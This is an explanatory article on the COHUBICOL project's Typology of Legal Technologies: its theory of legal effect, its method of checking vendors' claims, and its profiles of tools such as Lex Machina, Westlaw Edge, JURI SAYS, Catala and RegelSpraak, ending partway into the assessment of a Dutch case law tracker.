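# The COHUBICOL Typology of Legal Technologies

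## The COHUBICOL project and its question about legal effect

The Typology of Legal Technologies is a free online tool for examining legal technology (legal tech), which includes software, datasets and programming languages built to support or replace legal work. The lawyers and computer scientists of COHUBICOL ("Counting as a Human Being in the Era of Computational Law") released it in November 2022. The European Research Council funded this research project from 2019 to 2024. For each of 30 systems, the team recorded the developers' claims, looked for public evidence to support them, and asked how using the system could affect legal protection, meaning people's practical ability to rely on their rights and to contest decisions, including those of the state.

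Mireille Hildebrandt was the project's principal investigator. She is a professor of law and technology at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) and also holds a chair in computer science at Radboud University in the Netherlands. VUB describes the project as joining lawyers from Brussels with computer scientists from Radboud. Laurence Diver, a postdoctoral legal researcher, designed and built the Typology's structure and interface. A larger group produced the contents, and *Typology of Legal Technologies* (Diver, McBride and colleagues, 2022) lists eleven authors, with Hildebrandt last. Diver, Pauline McBride and Masha Medvedeva led the work, according to *LSTS co-lead Prof. Hildebrandt presents Typology of Legal Tech* (Nidoy, 2023).

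The tool is mainly meant to help people answer the question "what is the effect on legal effect?", as Diver and colleagues phrase it. "Legal effect" is a lawyer's term, and most of the project's theory explains what it means.

### Legal effect

When two people sign a contract for the sale of a car, the buyer takes on a duty to pay and the seller a duty to transfer ownership, and each gains a right to the other's performance. This change in their legal position is the legal effect of the contract, and it happens without any physical change to the car. The example comes from *Legal Effect* by Emilie van den Hoven, who wrote the project's working definition of the term.

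The explanation starts from the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that some utterances describe the world while others do what they say. An officiant who says "I pronounce you married" marries the couple by saying it. Austin called such utterances performatives. They work only under certain conditions, so a passer-by who says the same words to the couple does not marry them. In law, the conditions come from legislation, case law, custom and fundamental principles, and they differ between jurisdictions. When an act meets them, the legal consequence follows. That consequence can be narrower than it looks. A person who steals a car becomes punishable, but may never be punished. Written acts such as statutes and judgments are also performatives. Van den Hoven adds that all of this depends on a background of shared beliefs and practice.

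The project's lawyers insist that a legal effect is neither physically caused nor logically deduced. COHUBICOL's *Conclusions*, the closing chapter of its study of existing law, again uses marriage to illustrate the point about causes. A broker who talks a couple into marrying has influenced them, but this has no legal effect. The couple are married once the registrar has spoken, even though the registrar influences nobody.

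Judgments often look like deductions. A court states a rule (whoever does X must pay damages), finds a fact (this person did X) and draws the conclusion. Hildebrandt accepts that the justification of a decision takes this form, but she argued in *Typologising Legal Techs* (Hildebrandt, 2022), a keynote to the legal informatics conference JURIX, that logic does not choose the rule. Someone has to select it, read it in the light of the facts, and read the facts in the light of the rule. COHUBICOL therefore treats the syllogism as a test of whether a norm applies, not as a way of finding the answer. A court with an earlier ruling in front of it may reason that the new case is like the old one, so the same rule governs, or that it differs, so the rule does not. Both arguments are valid in form, so the outcome depends on whether the cases are judged to be alike and on who has the legal power to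 make that judgement.

This argument depends mainly on how the premises are chosen and interpreted. Exceptions to rules, such as self-defence to the rule that killers are punishable, would not be enough to support it. Defeasible logics, which Hildebrandt's keynote discusses, can handle exceptions because they allow a conclusion to be withdrawn when new information is added.

Hildebrandt also argues that statistical predictions cannot justify legal decisions. In the opening chapter of *Research Study on Text-Driven Law* (2023), by Diver, Duarte and colleagues, she cites a 2020 ruling in which a court in The Hague found the Dutch government's fraud-detection system SyRI unlawful. The court quoted advice from the Council of State that algorithms can predict the outcome of lawsuits with reasonable accuracy, but cannot justify their predictions in law because they do not make them on the merits.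 Hildebrandt adds that even a full explanation of how an algorithm reached its prediction would not be a legal reason, just as a judge's bad temper may explain a ruling but cannot justify it. This objection applies however accurate the predictions become.

### From printed text to the courts

Hildebrandt uses the concept of "affordance" to explain why it matters whether law runs on paper or on software. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". A stair affords climbing to a person but not to a fish, so the affordance depends on both the stair and the climber. Pauline McBride explains in *Introduction*, the first chapter of the project's study of computational law, that Hildebrandt extends the idea in two directions. Text and the printing press afford the kind of law we have, and that law in turn affords people protection.

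In Hildebrandt's account, a speaker can correct a listener who has misunderstood, but legislators cannot do this for a printed statute, because its readers are many and far away and the legislators may since have been voted out. So readers have to interpret the text themselves. Because natural language is ambiguous, they can reasonably disagree, and a citizen can argue that the government has misread its own law. Someone has to settle these disputes so that people know where they stand, and an independent court does so within limits that statutes and earlier rulings set. The government that issues a rule therefore does not have the final say on its meaning. Hildebrandt says this distinguishes the Rule of Law from rule by law, in which governments enforce their own reading of their own norms.

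COHUBICOL calls this kind of law "text-driven law". Hildebrandt considers its ambiguity a merit because it lets courts adapt old words to new circumstances and gives people something to contest.

Hildebrandt holds that printing made independent courts possible, not that it caused them, since people still had to build and defend the institutions. In *Law As an Affordance* (2016), a reply to five critics, she expressly disowned technological determinism. This modesty is sensible, but it makes her claim hard to refute. A country with printing presses and no independent judges is not a counterexample, because the claim is only about what print makes possible.

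### What code and statistics might change

The Typology rests on the inference that if legal protection depends partly on properties of text, nobody can assume that it will survive a move to another medium. Diver and colleagues write that the resulting disruption might be positive or negative and that one has to investigate to find out which.

When a benefits rule is written as computer code, someone must settle the meaning of any ambiguous condition before the first application arrives, because a program cannot run on ambiguity. That interpretation, made in a design meeting, then applies to every later applicant. With machine learning, developers instead choose which past judgments to include, how to label them and which variables the model may use. Hildebrandt leaves open whether this narrows the room for adapting the law, because developers have fixed one reading, or widens it, because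 a model can take account of far more circumstances than a general rule. She also accepts the practical case for automation, since legal research can involve thousands or millions of documents, more than any lawyer can study in detail.

A system need not decide anything to matter here. COHUBICOL separates having legal effect from having an effect on legal effect, and works through some hypothetical cases:

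- A court lets software reject as inadmissible any case with less than a 5% predicted chance of success. The output itself changes the litigant's legal position, so it has legal effect.
- A court registrar uses predictions only to decide which cases in a backlog go first. The software decides no case, but for those at the back of the queue the law may have changed by the time a judge reads the file.
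- Software flags a company for breaking a rule and a civil servant decides on the fine. Formally the official decides. People tend to follow the machine, though, and in practice this may come close to the software deciding.

Legal search is the most ordinary example. A lawyer looks for precedents with a tool that ranks them by some measure of relevance. The ranking shapes what she reads, which shapes her argument and may in turn shape the ruling. Diver and colleagues conclude that there will always be some impact, though its desirability will vary. "Always" is a strong word for a claim they support with reasoning and one illustration. It is an empirical question how large the impact is compared with that of the habits and blind spots of a lawyer searching an index by hand.

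Hildebrandt's remedy is "legal protection by design", which means designing software so that people can contest what it does. She suggests an objection or appeal button that connects the person affected to a competent human being.

### Susskind's cheaper law

The best-known account of legal technology is about price. In *The End of Lawyers?* (2008), Richard Susskind, a British adviser on information technology to law firms and courts, argued that legal services go through five stages. A lawyer first drafts a contract from a blank sheet (bespoke), then reuses standard paragraphs (standardised), then answers prompts from an in-house system (systematised). Next, the firm lets clients use the system themselves (packaged), and finally any supplier can sell the same thing (commoditised). Once several firms sell it, competition pushes the price towards the cost of copying and distributing information,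 which is almost nothing on the web. Susskind compares clients to people who buy drills because they want holes. In his view, clients want solutions and have no special attachment to lawyers.

McBride agrees that technology will transform legal practice, but she objects to the word "commoditisation" because it suggests a new way of delivering more or less the same output. She argues that whether the output is the same needs to be investigated. The word also plays down the technology's own role, the character of law as an institution, and effects on the system beyond the individual client. She notes that even on Susskind's account, handing tasks to machines creates new practices and new centres of power.

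The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Susskind's hole in the wall is a fair picture of an undisputed debt, because the creditor wants the money and online collection gets it more cheaply. It fits badly where the meaning of a rule is in dispute, because the argument that one client pays for can end up in a precedent that binds other people. McBride's reply works for cases like that, but it is conceptual and does not show that clients of commoditised services have lost protection. It also does not answer the best point on Susskind's side, that a right to contest is worth little to someone who cannot afford to use it.

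### The part a critic could reject

Hildebrandt's argument partly describes how law works and partly sets out a view of what law ought to be. COHUBICOL says openly that it takes "a specific normative position on the Rule of Law". On that position, law is a practice of argument, and a norm that nobody can contest in court is discipline, management or administration rather than a legal norm. Hildebrandt calls her conception hermeneutical, meaning centred on interpretation, and opposes it to legal positivism, which separates what the law is from what it should be. Positivists, as she portrays them, think that a clear rule simply calls for obedience, and code suits that view much better than it suits hers.

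Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie reject Hildebrandt's position. In *The Legal Singularity* (2023), they look forward to a legal order in which computation resolves practically any legal question at once. They see uncertainty as a source of injustice because it puts advice beyond the reach of ordinary people and lets the powerful exploit gaps in the law. Markou (2026) reports in *Engineered Autopoiesis* that they place Hildebrandt among critics who credit law with an "unquantifiable essence". They answer that computational law uses the same established rules and established facts as any other legal reasoning, and that the human reasoning these critics defend has produced predictable injustices, particularly for women and people of colour. Markou, himself one of the critics they answer, objects that Hildebrandt's claim is about the properties of text as a medium, not a mysterious essence. He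 seems right about that. The word "established" also assumes the point in dispute, since Hildebrandt argues against deduction on the grounds that legal reasoning consists mostly of establishing the rule and the facts. But no theory of interpretation refutes the charge that human reasoning has produced unjust outcomes.

Other critics are milder. The Dutch scholar Johan Wolswinkel has proposed a right to algorithmic decision-making to guard against arbitrary officials. Hildebrandt replies that he confuses discretion with arbitrariness. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, agree with her that law is changing in consequential ways but warn against exaggerating how new the change is. They discuss only code that makes violations impossible or very difficult, not prediction. The speech-act premise has critics too. *Why Legal Rules Are Not Speech Acts and What Follows from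 That?* argues that speech-act theory is a poor framework for written discourse, and van den Hoven concedes that the theory's literature has paid little attention to writing.

Much of the Typology would stand even if a reader sided with the positivists. Positivists also need the notion of legal effect, whether or not they draw on Austin, because they too need to know who owes what to whom. The search tool would still change what the lawyer reads, and checking makers' claims against public evidence requires no philosophy of law. But the reader would drop the presumption that less room for interpretation means less protection. Aidid and Alarie could see a welcome end to doubt in the same system where Hildebrandt sees a meaning fixed too early.

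This theory does not establish what any particular product does, so in autumn 2020 the team decided to ground the research by mapping existing systems, whether proofs of concept or products on the market.

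## Choosing and classifying thirty systems, 2020 to 2022

The team drafted its types of legal technology, such as legal search and prediction of judgments, before choosing any systems, then reworked them heavily as it studied real examples. *FAQs & methodology* (Diver, McBride and colleagues, 2022) describes about nine months in which lawyers and computer scientists worked out together what makers claimed for each system and what it could probably do. They also compiled a vocabulary of computer science terms, partly to help the lawyers understand how developers reason about their systems and what testing a system involves. The team dates its main research on some systems to October 2021 and on others to March 2022, so the nine months cannot simply have been the first nine.

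Each profile, the Typology's page on one system, began as a Word file. Diver wrote on the COHUBICOL blog that the method and the interface developed together over almost two years, and that the team struggled to decide what a typology is for and what it should include. He thought a 120-page report would have reached only a small fraction of the tool's audience. In September 2022 the team demonstrated a draft to lawyers, computer scientists and social scientists at Radboud, and COHUBICOL (2022) reports incorporating some of their suggestions before the launch. Diver and colleagues published the Typology on 4 November 2022.

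### What went in and what stayed out

A system qualified if using it might influence legal effect, whether or not its makers intended this. The team looked at qualifying systems on the market and in academic research, and picked those it thought could matter most.

The typology left out smart policing, e-discovery (software that sifts documents for evidence in litigation), law firms' internal knowledge management, and systems that support the business processes of courts. Diver and colleagues explain that they had limited time and wanted to concentrate on systems that support or replace the "making" of law by courts, law firms or legislators.

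The shortage of time is the more convincing reason for the exclusions. If legal technology always has some impact on legal effect, as the team holds, the criterion excludes nothing, and someone still has to decide which impacts matter most. Diver and colleagues more or less accept this, since they call relevance a matter of judgement not suited to measurement. But the exclusions fit poorly with the project's own reasoning. COHUBICOL's hypothetical registrar with the backlog, for instance, is running a business process of a court. Excluding e-discovery is a similar problem. If a search engine matters because it shapes which precedents a lawyer reads, software that shapes which evidence she reads should matter too.

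### Types, tokens and overlaps

The team wanted a typology, in which a system can belong to several categories, rather than a taxonomy, in which it can belong to only one, as an animal belongs to one species. For example, Westlaw Edge, a legal research platform, has three labels for what it does: litigation analytics, search of case law and search of legislation.

The categories are "types" and the individual examples are "tokens". Legal search is a type and Westlaw Edge is a token of it. Hildebrandt compares types to the meaning of a term (connotation) and tokens to the things it refers to (denotation), and says that types and tokens define each other. A researcher uses a rough idea of legal search to choose which products to look at, and may change the idea after looking at them closely.

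Lex Machina, an American litigation analytics platform, shows why it is useful to let categories overlap. It produces statistics about past cases and no forecasts, but it is advertised to lawyers as a way to predict what courts and judges will do, and lawyers can use the statistics for that. A strict taxonomy would have to classify it as either analytics or prediction.

One of the team's distinctions looks like a taxonomy. A data-driven system learns from training data and a code-driven system does not, so by definition nothing can be both. But a commercial product can bundle both kinds. According to COHUBICOL's *Westlaw Edge*, the platform's tool for comparing versions of a statute uses no machine learning, while its Quick Check feature combines hand-written rules with trained ranking models.

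### The systems covered

Quick Check is an example of legal search. A lawyer uploads a brief, and the software splits it into legal issues and looks for related cases among about 12 million court opinions. It also uses citations and records of which cases other users opened in the same session. Ranking models trained on more than 10,000 examples graded by lawyers then order the candidates. COHUBICOL points out that such models measure relevance by statistical correlation, which may differ from legal relevance.

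The systems for prediction of judgment include JURI SAYS, a website that forecasts whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation. Masha Medvedeva, one of the Typology's three lead authors, built it with colleagues. COHUBICOL's *JURI SAYS* lists her among the creators but gives only her post at the University of Groningen, so readers have to check the Typology's author list to notice the connection. The assessment is still critical of the system and includes the objection that a model trained on past cases is biased towards the status quo.

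COHUBICOL's *Lex Machina* classifies the platform of that name as litigation analytics. Catala, a programming language for tax law, is an example of legislation written as code. COHUBICOL's *Code-driven*, a glossary that links technical terms to entries in the Typology, also lists Akoma Ntoso, a markup language for legal texts, and Blawx, a tool for writing legal rules with little or no programming. The oldest dated entry it mentions is a 1986 paper in which Sergot and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program.

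Academic papers have their own category because research results shape what people believe the technology can do. COHUBICOL's *Exploring the Use of Text Classification in the Legal Domain* examines a 2017 paper in which Sulea and colleagues reported 98.6% accuracy in predicting rulings of the French Court of Cassation. They had tried to remove words from the judgments that gave away the outcome, but some remained, so in some cases the program could find the verdict in the text.

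The thirty systems include datasets because developers often treat training data as the "ground truth" against which they measure a system. Hildebrandt (2023), in *A Typology of Legal Technologies*, a talk at the Court of Justice of the European Union, argued that people can turn the same real-world matter into data in different ways, and that it matters which way they do it.

### The classifying fields

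Besides labels for function, the team defined these fields:

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code-driven or data-driven | Whether the system learns from training data; programming languages count as code-driven and training datasets as data-driven | Catala is code-driven |
| Form | Proof of concept, component of another system, dataset, application or platform | Jus Mundi, a search tool for international law, is a platform |
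| Intended users | The people or bodies that the makers expect to deploy it | Courts, law firms, litigants, researchers |
| Automation or support | Whether it is meant to take decisions without human intervention or to help people decide | Catala carries the label "automated decision-making" |
| In use | Whether its intended users currently deploy it | Lex Machina is on sale |
| Creators | Who developed the system, wrote the language or paper, or collected and curated the data | A legal publisher made Westlaw Edge |
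| Access | How users can get it, including whether a paper is open access or code is open source | Catala is open source |

None of these fields records who is subject to a system's output. "Intended users" means those who deploy the system, so the intended user of a tax authority's software would be the authority, not the taxpayer. This is an odd gap in the filters for a project about legal protection, although the team does consider affected people when it assesses potential legal impact.

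### A judge looks for a forecast

COHUBICOL's *How to use the Typology* sets two exercises. In the first, the reader plays a judge, an entrepreneur or a software developer interested in forecasting court decisions. The judge sets one filter to "courts" as end-user and another to "prediction of judgment". In the sample answer, she explores four applications (Jus Mundi, Westlaw Edge, JURI SAYS and Moonlit) and finds a paper on Brazilian courts that matches both filters.

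The applications are of little use to the judge. COHUBICOL's *Jus Mundi* describes a service that profiles arbitrators and finds treaties and arbitral awards in several languages. Like Westlaw Edge, it has no prediction label, so she presumably found it using only the "courts" filter. Moonlit searches for documents and summarises them by extracting important sentences.

JURI SAYS comes closest to what she wants. It works from "communicated cases", documents that the Strasbourg court sends to the accused state before judgment. But these contain only the applicant's account, and most applications are never communicated. The site publishes each prediction only after the judgment, although COHUBICOL notes that the method could be used on pending cases. Medvedeva and her co-authors themselves oppose using machine learning to make judicial decisions where human rights are at stake.

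COHUBICOL's *Predicting Brazilian court decisions (Lage-Freitas et al. 2019)* describes a prototype that sorts appeals into successful, partly successful and unsuccessful. Lage-Freitas and colleagues used 4,043 cases, but they took the texts from the judgments, which have not been written when someone needs a forecast. They also tried to predict whether the judges would be unanimous. Of 2,274 decisions, 2,229 were unanimous, so a program that always answered "unanimous" would be right 98% of the time. They reported an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 98.46%, but did not say how many of the 45 split decisions the model identified. On a balanced sample of 45 unanimous and 45 split decisions, the score fell to 76.94%.

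The one result that meets both of the judge's conditions therefore cannot forecast anything. COHUBICOL expects her to be dissatisfied and hopes that she will ask the next vendor better questions. That is a reasonable lesson, but the filter's wording contributes to the problem. It uses the word "prediction", which the team cautions in its profile of the Brazilian paper may mislead lawyers and policymakers into thinking that the field is more advanced than it is. The filter sorts systems by the task their makers set themselves, so a user who reads only the filters will not learn whether the makers succeeded.

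### Two ways to program tax law

In the second exercise, the user looks for tools that could apply tax law automatically. The filters "automated decision-making" and "legislation: execution" lead to Catala and RegelSpraak. The user then ticks a box beside each, and the two profiles appear side by side at the bottom of the page.

With Catala, a lawyer and a programmer work through a statute together and write code next to each provision. Statutes often state a general rule and then exceptions, so Catala allows several definitions of the same quantity, each with its own condition. If two conditions hold at once, the definition given precedence in the code applies. A compiler then translates the code into ordinary programming languages. According to COHUBICOL's *Catala*, the developers proved the core steps of this translation correct. Their version of part of French family benefits law also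 gave the same amounts as the state's online calculator.

RegelSpraak is a restricted form of Dutch that people can read and computers can execute. The Dutch tax administration has developed it since about 2011. According to COHUBICOL's *RegelSpraak*, analysts annotate the legislation and draw up test cases, then write each rule as a result followed by its conditions. A tax expert checks the test results, software translates the rules for a commercial rule engine, and the staff run the tests again. COHUBICOL found no discussion of an independent external check in the literature.

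Catala and RegelSpraak differ most in public access. Anyone can inspect Catala's compiler and examples, but the tax administration has published neither its rules nor RegelSpraak's technical specification. COHUBICOL uses this difference to ask which legal technologies ought to be open. The comparison also suggests that outsiders could examine the system that mattered less to taxpayers, since Catala was still a research project when the team studied it, while RegelSpraak was already in use at the tax administration.

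Making the code open would not show that it states the law correctly. In both profiles, the team objects that the people who write the rules as code usually have no legal authority to decide what the rules mean, and that updating the code to reflect new court rulings may be costly. Manually translating law into Catala is also still labour-intensive, according to *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025), which introduces a benchmark for having language models do it.

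### Are thirty systems enough?

Diver and colleagues consider the set "sufficiently representative" of the types they find most relevant, now and in the foreseeable future. This is hard to test because their own judgement of relevance defines what the set should represent. They write on the tool's front page that they handpicked the systems to demonstrate the potential impact of legal technology on legal effect. The sample is therefore not neutral, and the Typology cannot show how common such an impact is across the market.

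A fairer test is whether one system can represent others of its type, and the profiles give mixed evidence. The team lists five main issues each for Catala and RegelSpraak, and four are nearly identical, so someone who had studied only one of these languages would know most of what to ask about the other. JURI SAYS and the Brazilian paper are both classified under prediction, but a reader who took either as typical would be misled about the other. They have no listed main issues in common, largely because they start from different documents.

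The forward-looking part of the claim was tested early, when OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four weeks after the Typology came out. Hildebrandt discussed ChatGPT in her May 2023 talk on the Typology. The definition of a data-driven system is broad enough to include chatbots, but the issues found in older search and prediction tools may not carry over to them, given the differences within the prediction type.

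The team responds to complaints about gaps by saying that it never aimed for completeness. Hildebrandt told the JURIX audience that being exhaustive is "boring and not helpful", and that the point was not to do the work for those concerned. For the same reason, the team does not treat the Typology as a list open to submissions. This answers the complaint that a particular product is missing, but not the question of balance, because a set of any size can be representative or skewed. The better defence is that COHUBICOL's tutorial encourages readers to choose a legal technology themselves and work out how it would fit the framework.

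## How a profile tests a maker's claims

Readers who want to assess a technology of their own can follow the steps that the team used for its thirty systems. Diver and colleagues do not number these steps, but the profiles follow a common form. McBride, Diver and Medvedeva also turned the method into a half-day exercise for a 2023 conference on AI and law in Braga, which COHUBICOL's *Method for Evaluating Legal Technologies (MELT)* outlines. Put together, the procedure looks like this:

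1. Collect the maker's public claims from its website, brochures, videos and papers. Quote them word for word and link to archived copies, since web pages change.
2. Sort the claims into essential features (what the system does), rationale and benefits (why anyone would want it) and design choices (how the makers built it).
3. Look for papers, code, patents and descriptions of data that bear on each claim.
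4. List the technical gaps, such as a stage that nobody explains or a performance figure that nobody reports.
5. Ask how a user could check the system's performance.
6. Ask who might use the system, where and for what, including uses its makers did not intend, and what this could do to legal effect.

In the Braga exercise, groups of up to eight lawyers, computer scientists and software developers were to assess real products and compare their findings. The organisers wanted participants to notice that people from different disciplines read the same claim differently. For example, a lawyer may take "relevant" to mean that a case bears on her legal argument, while a computer scientist may take it to mean that the case scored highly on some measure.

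### What counts as evidence

In her 2023 talk, Hildebrandt listed mathematical verification, empirical validation and certification as ways to substantiate a claim. She illustrated the difficulty with the real-world goal "do justice". Developers turn this into a requirement, such as treating like cases alike, then into a specification, such as training a language model on relevant case law, and finally into code. Verification can show that the code is mathematically correct given the specification, but not that the specification captures the requirement or that meeting the requirement would do justice. Accuracy tests are similarly limited because they compare the output with a "ground truth" that somebody had to choose.

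Westlaw Edge is among the better documented products. COHUBICOL reports that the publisher's researchers tested Quick Check, its tool for finding cases related to a brief, on nearly 500 briefs. They rated 39% of the recommended cases highly relevant, 60.5% relevant and 0.5% irrelevant. The tool found no highly relevant case for about a third of the legal issues in the briefs. These figures are useful, but they depend on how the graders understood relevance. COHUBICOL could not establish which of the publisher's research systems were used in its commercial products.

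The team found no certification for Westlaw Edge. To help users judge the product's effectiveness, the team points instead to a free trial, a librarian's reviews, an industry award and a contract to supply the US federal courts. The award and the contract are weak evidence, because the people who liked or bought the product may have had no better information than other customers.

### Lex Machina, from claim to verdict

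Lex Machina, a litigation analytics platform, grew out of a Stanford University project to make patent litigation more transparent. It became a company in 2010, and LexisNexis bought it in 2015. COHUBICOL dates its main research on the product to March 2022.

The two essential features the team recorded were predicting what courts, judges, lawyers and parties will do, and viewing and comparing what they did in the past. The claimed benefits were litigation strategies more likely to succeed and "days and weeks" less preparation. The team's only source on design choices was an infographic titled "How it works".

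The company's website invited customers to "Predict the behavior of courts, judges, lawyers and parties", but COHUBICOL found that the product does not output predictions and leaves the forecast to the lawyer. Elsewhere on the site, the company says that "lawyers can predict" outcomes with its data and concedes that technology cannot do so infallibly. The slogan is therefore not exactly false, but a hurried buyer could easily think the product makes forecasts.

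Whether a tool forecasts rulings or only charts past ones affects what anyone can check. JURI SAYS, the site that forecasts rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, publishes its accuracy rates, so COHUBICOL can point users to them. A chart of a judge's past rulings contains no forecast to compare with the outcome of the next case. If a lawyer uses the chart and misjudges that case, she is responsible for the mistake.

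Such a chart is also easy to overinterpret. If a judge has granted 60% of the motions to dismiss that came before her, a weak motion may be less likely than that to succeed, because lawyers who know the judge may have filed only strong ones. COHUBICOL warns that people without statistical training or further context may struggle to tell which conclusions the figures support.

The team then reconstructed how court records become statistics, using the company's website and a slide from a 2012 meetup:

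- Every 24 hours, the software collects documents from PACER (the US federal courts' online records), state courts, the patent office and the International Trade Commission.
- Text recognition software converts the PDF files into text, and an engine called Lexpressions extracts phrases from it.
- The Attorney Data Engine works out from signature blocks which lawyers acted in a case and in what role. It looks for inconsistencies and missing names, and a component called the Normalization Engine deals with misspelled names and changes in organisations.
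- The system identifies patents, findings, outcomes and damages, and links the documents in each case on a timeline.
- Legal experts review the cases that the software flags, and users see the results as charts and graphs.

An uncorrected error at an early stage carries through to the charts. The team singled out name matching because names follow no spelling rules, which makes misspellings hard to recognise. The company did not disclose how its software matches names or how often it succeeds. A hypothetical attorney has won 30 of her 50 cases, a rate of 60%. If the software fails to match a misspelling of her name in 20 of them, and she won 15 of those, her record would show 15 wins in 30 cases, or 50%, and a client comparing attorneys would have no reason to doubt the figure.

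Human review may catch such mistakes, but the company describes this review only for flagged cases. COHUBICOL remarks that the flagging, if it works well, could indicate which part of the system is underperforming. The company also had not said whether Lexpressions or another method identifies outcomes.

The team found no scientific publication describing how the product's components fit together. It lists a 2011 conference paper on risk analysis for intellectual property litigation, a GitHub site and the company's patents, but does not discuss their contents. The patents look like a missed opportunity, because the company says its Attorney Data Engine is patented and a patent has to describe how the invention works. A reader repeating the exercise could start with the patents, although a patent is unlikely to state how often the engine gets a name wrong.

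Without information on the training material, the techniques or their performance, COHUBICOL concluded that it was "hard to estimate" whether Lex Machina delivers the claimed benefits. The only way it could suggest for users to check the tool's effectiveness was a demo.

### From technical gaps to legal impact

In the Typology, "potential legal impact" means what a system might do to legal effect. The team asks how a technology might change the way law recognises, creates and settles disputes about legal states of affairs, such as ownership of a house or a tax debt. COHUBICOL set out these three questions in a later assessment of a Dutch case law tracker.

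Systems in the Typology can illustrate each question. Westlaw Edge includes a tool that warns lawyers when a precedent rests on a decision that courts have since overruled, and this warning may affect whether lawyers still recognise the precedent as good law. When a tax authority calculates assessments with rules written in RegelSpraak, the software helps create people's tax debts. Lex Machina bears mostly on disputes, since its maker offers it for comparing courts and planning motions. The questions overlap, because a precedent that lawyers stop citing is also no longer used in disputes.

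A search tool's ranking can shape a lawyer's argument, as in Diver and colleagues' example, and that influence comes from the designers' notion of relevance. Quick Check scores cases partly on how closely their wording and topic match the lawyer's brief and on how recent they are. An old judgment that states the governing rule in unfamiliar words could score poorly on both. The tool also uses citations, so the judgment may still rank well if later courts cited it often. Otherwise, the lawyer may argue from newer cases, and the judge may never hear about the old one. COHUBICOL adds that if one search platform became the standard in a jurisdiction, its design decisions could disproportionately affect legal practice there.

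COHUBICOL's main legal concern about Lex Machina is that lawyers may base their strategy on factors other than the legal merits of a case. The company advertises that customers can see which arguments "work before your judge". Lawyers who rely on this information may drop a sound argument because the judge has rejected similar ones, and the judge then has no occasion to reconsider. But lawyers traded opinions about judges long before they had software, and they never considered only the merits. COHUBICOL gives no evidence that analytics has made them care less about the merits. It repeats the concern in nearly the same words for Westlaw Edge and JURI SAYS, so the concern is better read as a hypothesis about this kind of tool than as a finding about Lex Machina.

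JURI SAYS also shows why the team considers unintended uses. Its creators present it as a proof of concept and a way to analyse case law, but the team asks what would happen if lawyers planned cases around its forecasts. The team names no unintended use for Lex Machina, but a government could use its charts to rate judges.

Diver and colleagues write that each profile summarises this assessment under the heading "Potential legal impact". But in the profiles of Lex Machina, JURI SAYS and Westlaw Edge, the legal concerns appear in the same list as the technical ones, at the start of the substantiation section. The team's tutorial also directs readers to that section for both. This makes the profiles quicker to read, but readers have to separate documented technical limits from speculation about how lawyers might behave.

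### Why explainability and bias come later

Much of the debate about AI in law concerns explainability (whether anyone can say why a system produced a given output) and bias (whether it is systematically skewed, for instance against a group of people). Diver and colleagues deliberately started with how a technology operates and what it can possibly offer, because they argue that users cannot assess explainability or bias until they understand this. They also prefer to examine early design decisions, such as the choice of training data, rather than treat a supposed trade-off between accuracy and opacity as the key to assessing legal technology, because these early decisions can have large effects later.

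A small study in the Westlaw Edge profile supports their caution. Researchers at the publisher showed two editors machine-written summaries of court cases, with highlights marking the passages the model had drawn on. The editors found highlights based on the model's own internal weights more useful and more trustworthy than highlights from a separate explanation method. The researchers also reported that about 75% of the machine's summaries were publishable with minor edits, compared with about 88% of the summaries that editors wrote from scratch. A helpful explanation could therefore make an editor trust the weaker summaries more without improving them.

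Still, the order need not be strict, because an explanation can itself test a claim. In the French Court of Cassation study, a list of the words that weighed most in the predictions might have immediately shown which ones revealed the verdict. JURI SAYS uses a type of model that lets its makers see how strongly each word or phrase counts towards finding a violation.

### Reading documents and testing products

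The method's main weakness is that it relies on public documents, which the team interprets with its own computer science expertise. One exception is COHUBICOL's *Casetext*, a profile of an American research and drafting service, in which the team reports using a demo period to examine Compose, a tool for writing briefs. The company compared Compose to an "automated associate", while COHUBICOL describes it as a library of templates that lawyers maintain, combined with a search tool. For Lex Machina, the team mentions a demo but doesn't report trying it.

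Reading documents can show that a claim lacks public support, but usually not that it is false. Lex Machina's name matching, for example, may be excellent even if public documents do not show it. Claims in academic papers are easier to refute because researchers publish more about their systems. Lage-Freitas and colleagues had said where their texts came from, so the team could show that the Brazilian system used texts that do not exist until after the judgment.

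As a result, openness attracts criticism. JURI SAYS, which its creators explained in detail in scientific articles, has four main issues in its profile, while Lex Machina has three. A reader who compared the two by counting issues would favour Lex Machina, about which less is known.

Hildebrandt blames the vendors for much of this. In Radboud University's *Computer output always lags behind; law is forward-looking*, she says that they often invoke "trade secrets" or intellectual property rights to stop anyone from inspecting how their products work. Their terms of service often leave the buyer to bear the risk of using them. She also criticises law firms and public bodies that buy software for fear of missing out and spend too little time or money on checking whether it works.

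She is right that secrecy makes it hard to find out why a system fails, but outsiders may still be able to find out whether it does. To test Lex Machina's name matching, researchers could pick fifty attorneys, compile their cases from court records by hand and compare the results with the platform's figures. They would need time and access to the product, but not its source code. Other researchers have since tested legal AI products directly. The Typology's team chose instead to cover many kinds of system, which is defensible for a project with limited time, but it left open the central question of whether several commercial products work as claimed.

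Diver and colleagues offer to correct demonstrable mistakes in the profiles but do not intend to keep them up to date, so the Lex Machina profile is evidence of what the public could learn in March 2022. A buyer today would have to repeat the search, but could still ask the vendor about the gaps in the old profile, such as how often the software assigns a case to the wrong attorney and whether the company will put that figure in the contract.

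## Use and standing since November 2022

The team presented the Typology on 3 November 2022 at its own conference on computational law and published it the next day. According to COHUBICOL's *Outreach activities*, by mid-December team members had also shown it to the Dutch AI Coalition, students at Radboud and Maastricht, and a Brussels audience interested in writing legislation as code. Hildebrandt gave her JURIX keynote on 16 December. A week later, three of her colleagues published the first assessment of a product outside the original thirty.

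### A Dutch case law tracker

The product was the Jurisprudentie Tracker from Recht.nl, a Dutch legal news platform that claimed 20,000 subscribers. Dutch judges decide more than a million cases a year and the judiciary publishes about 55,000 of them, a volume Recht.nl offered to make manageable. According to COHUBICOL, the company claimed that the tracker sorts every published case into 18 legal domains and 180 narrower categories. It also said that the tracker monitors more than 200 open public sources and more than 125 legal journals for discussion of cases, and ranks the most discussed cases of the past twelve months. Its advertising suggested that subscribers could do without most case law journals.

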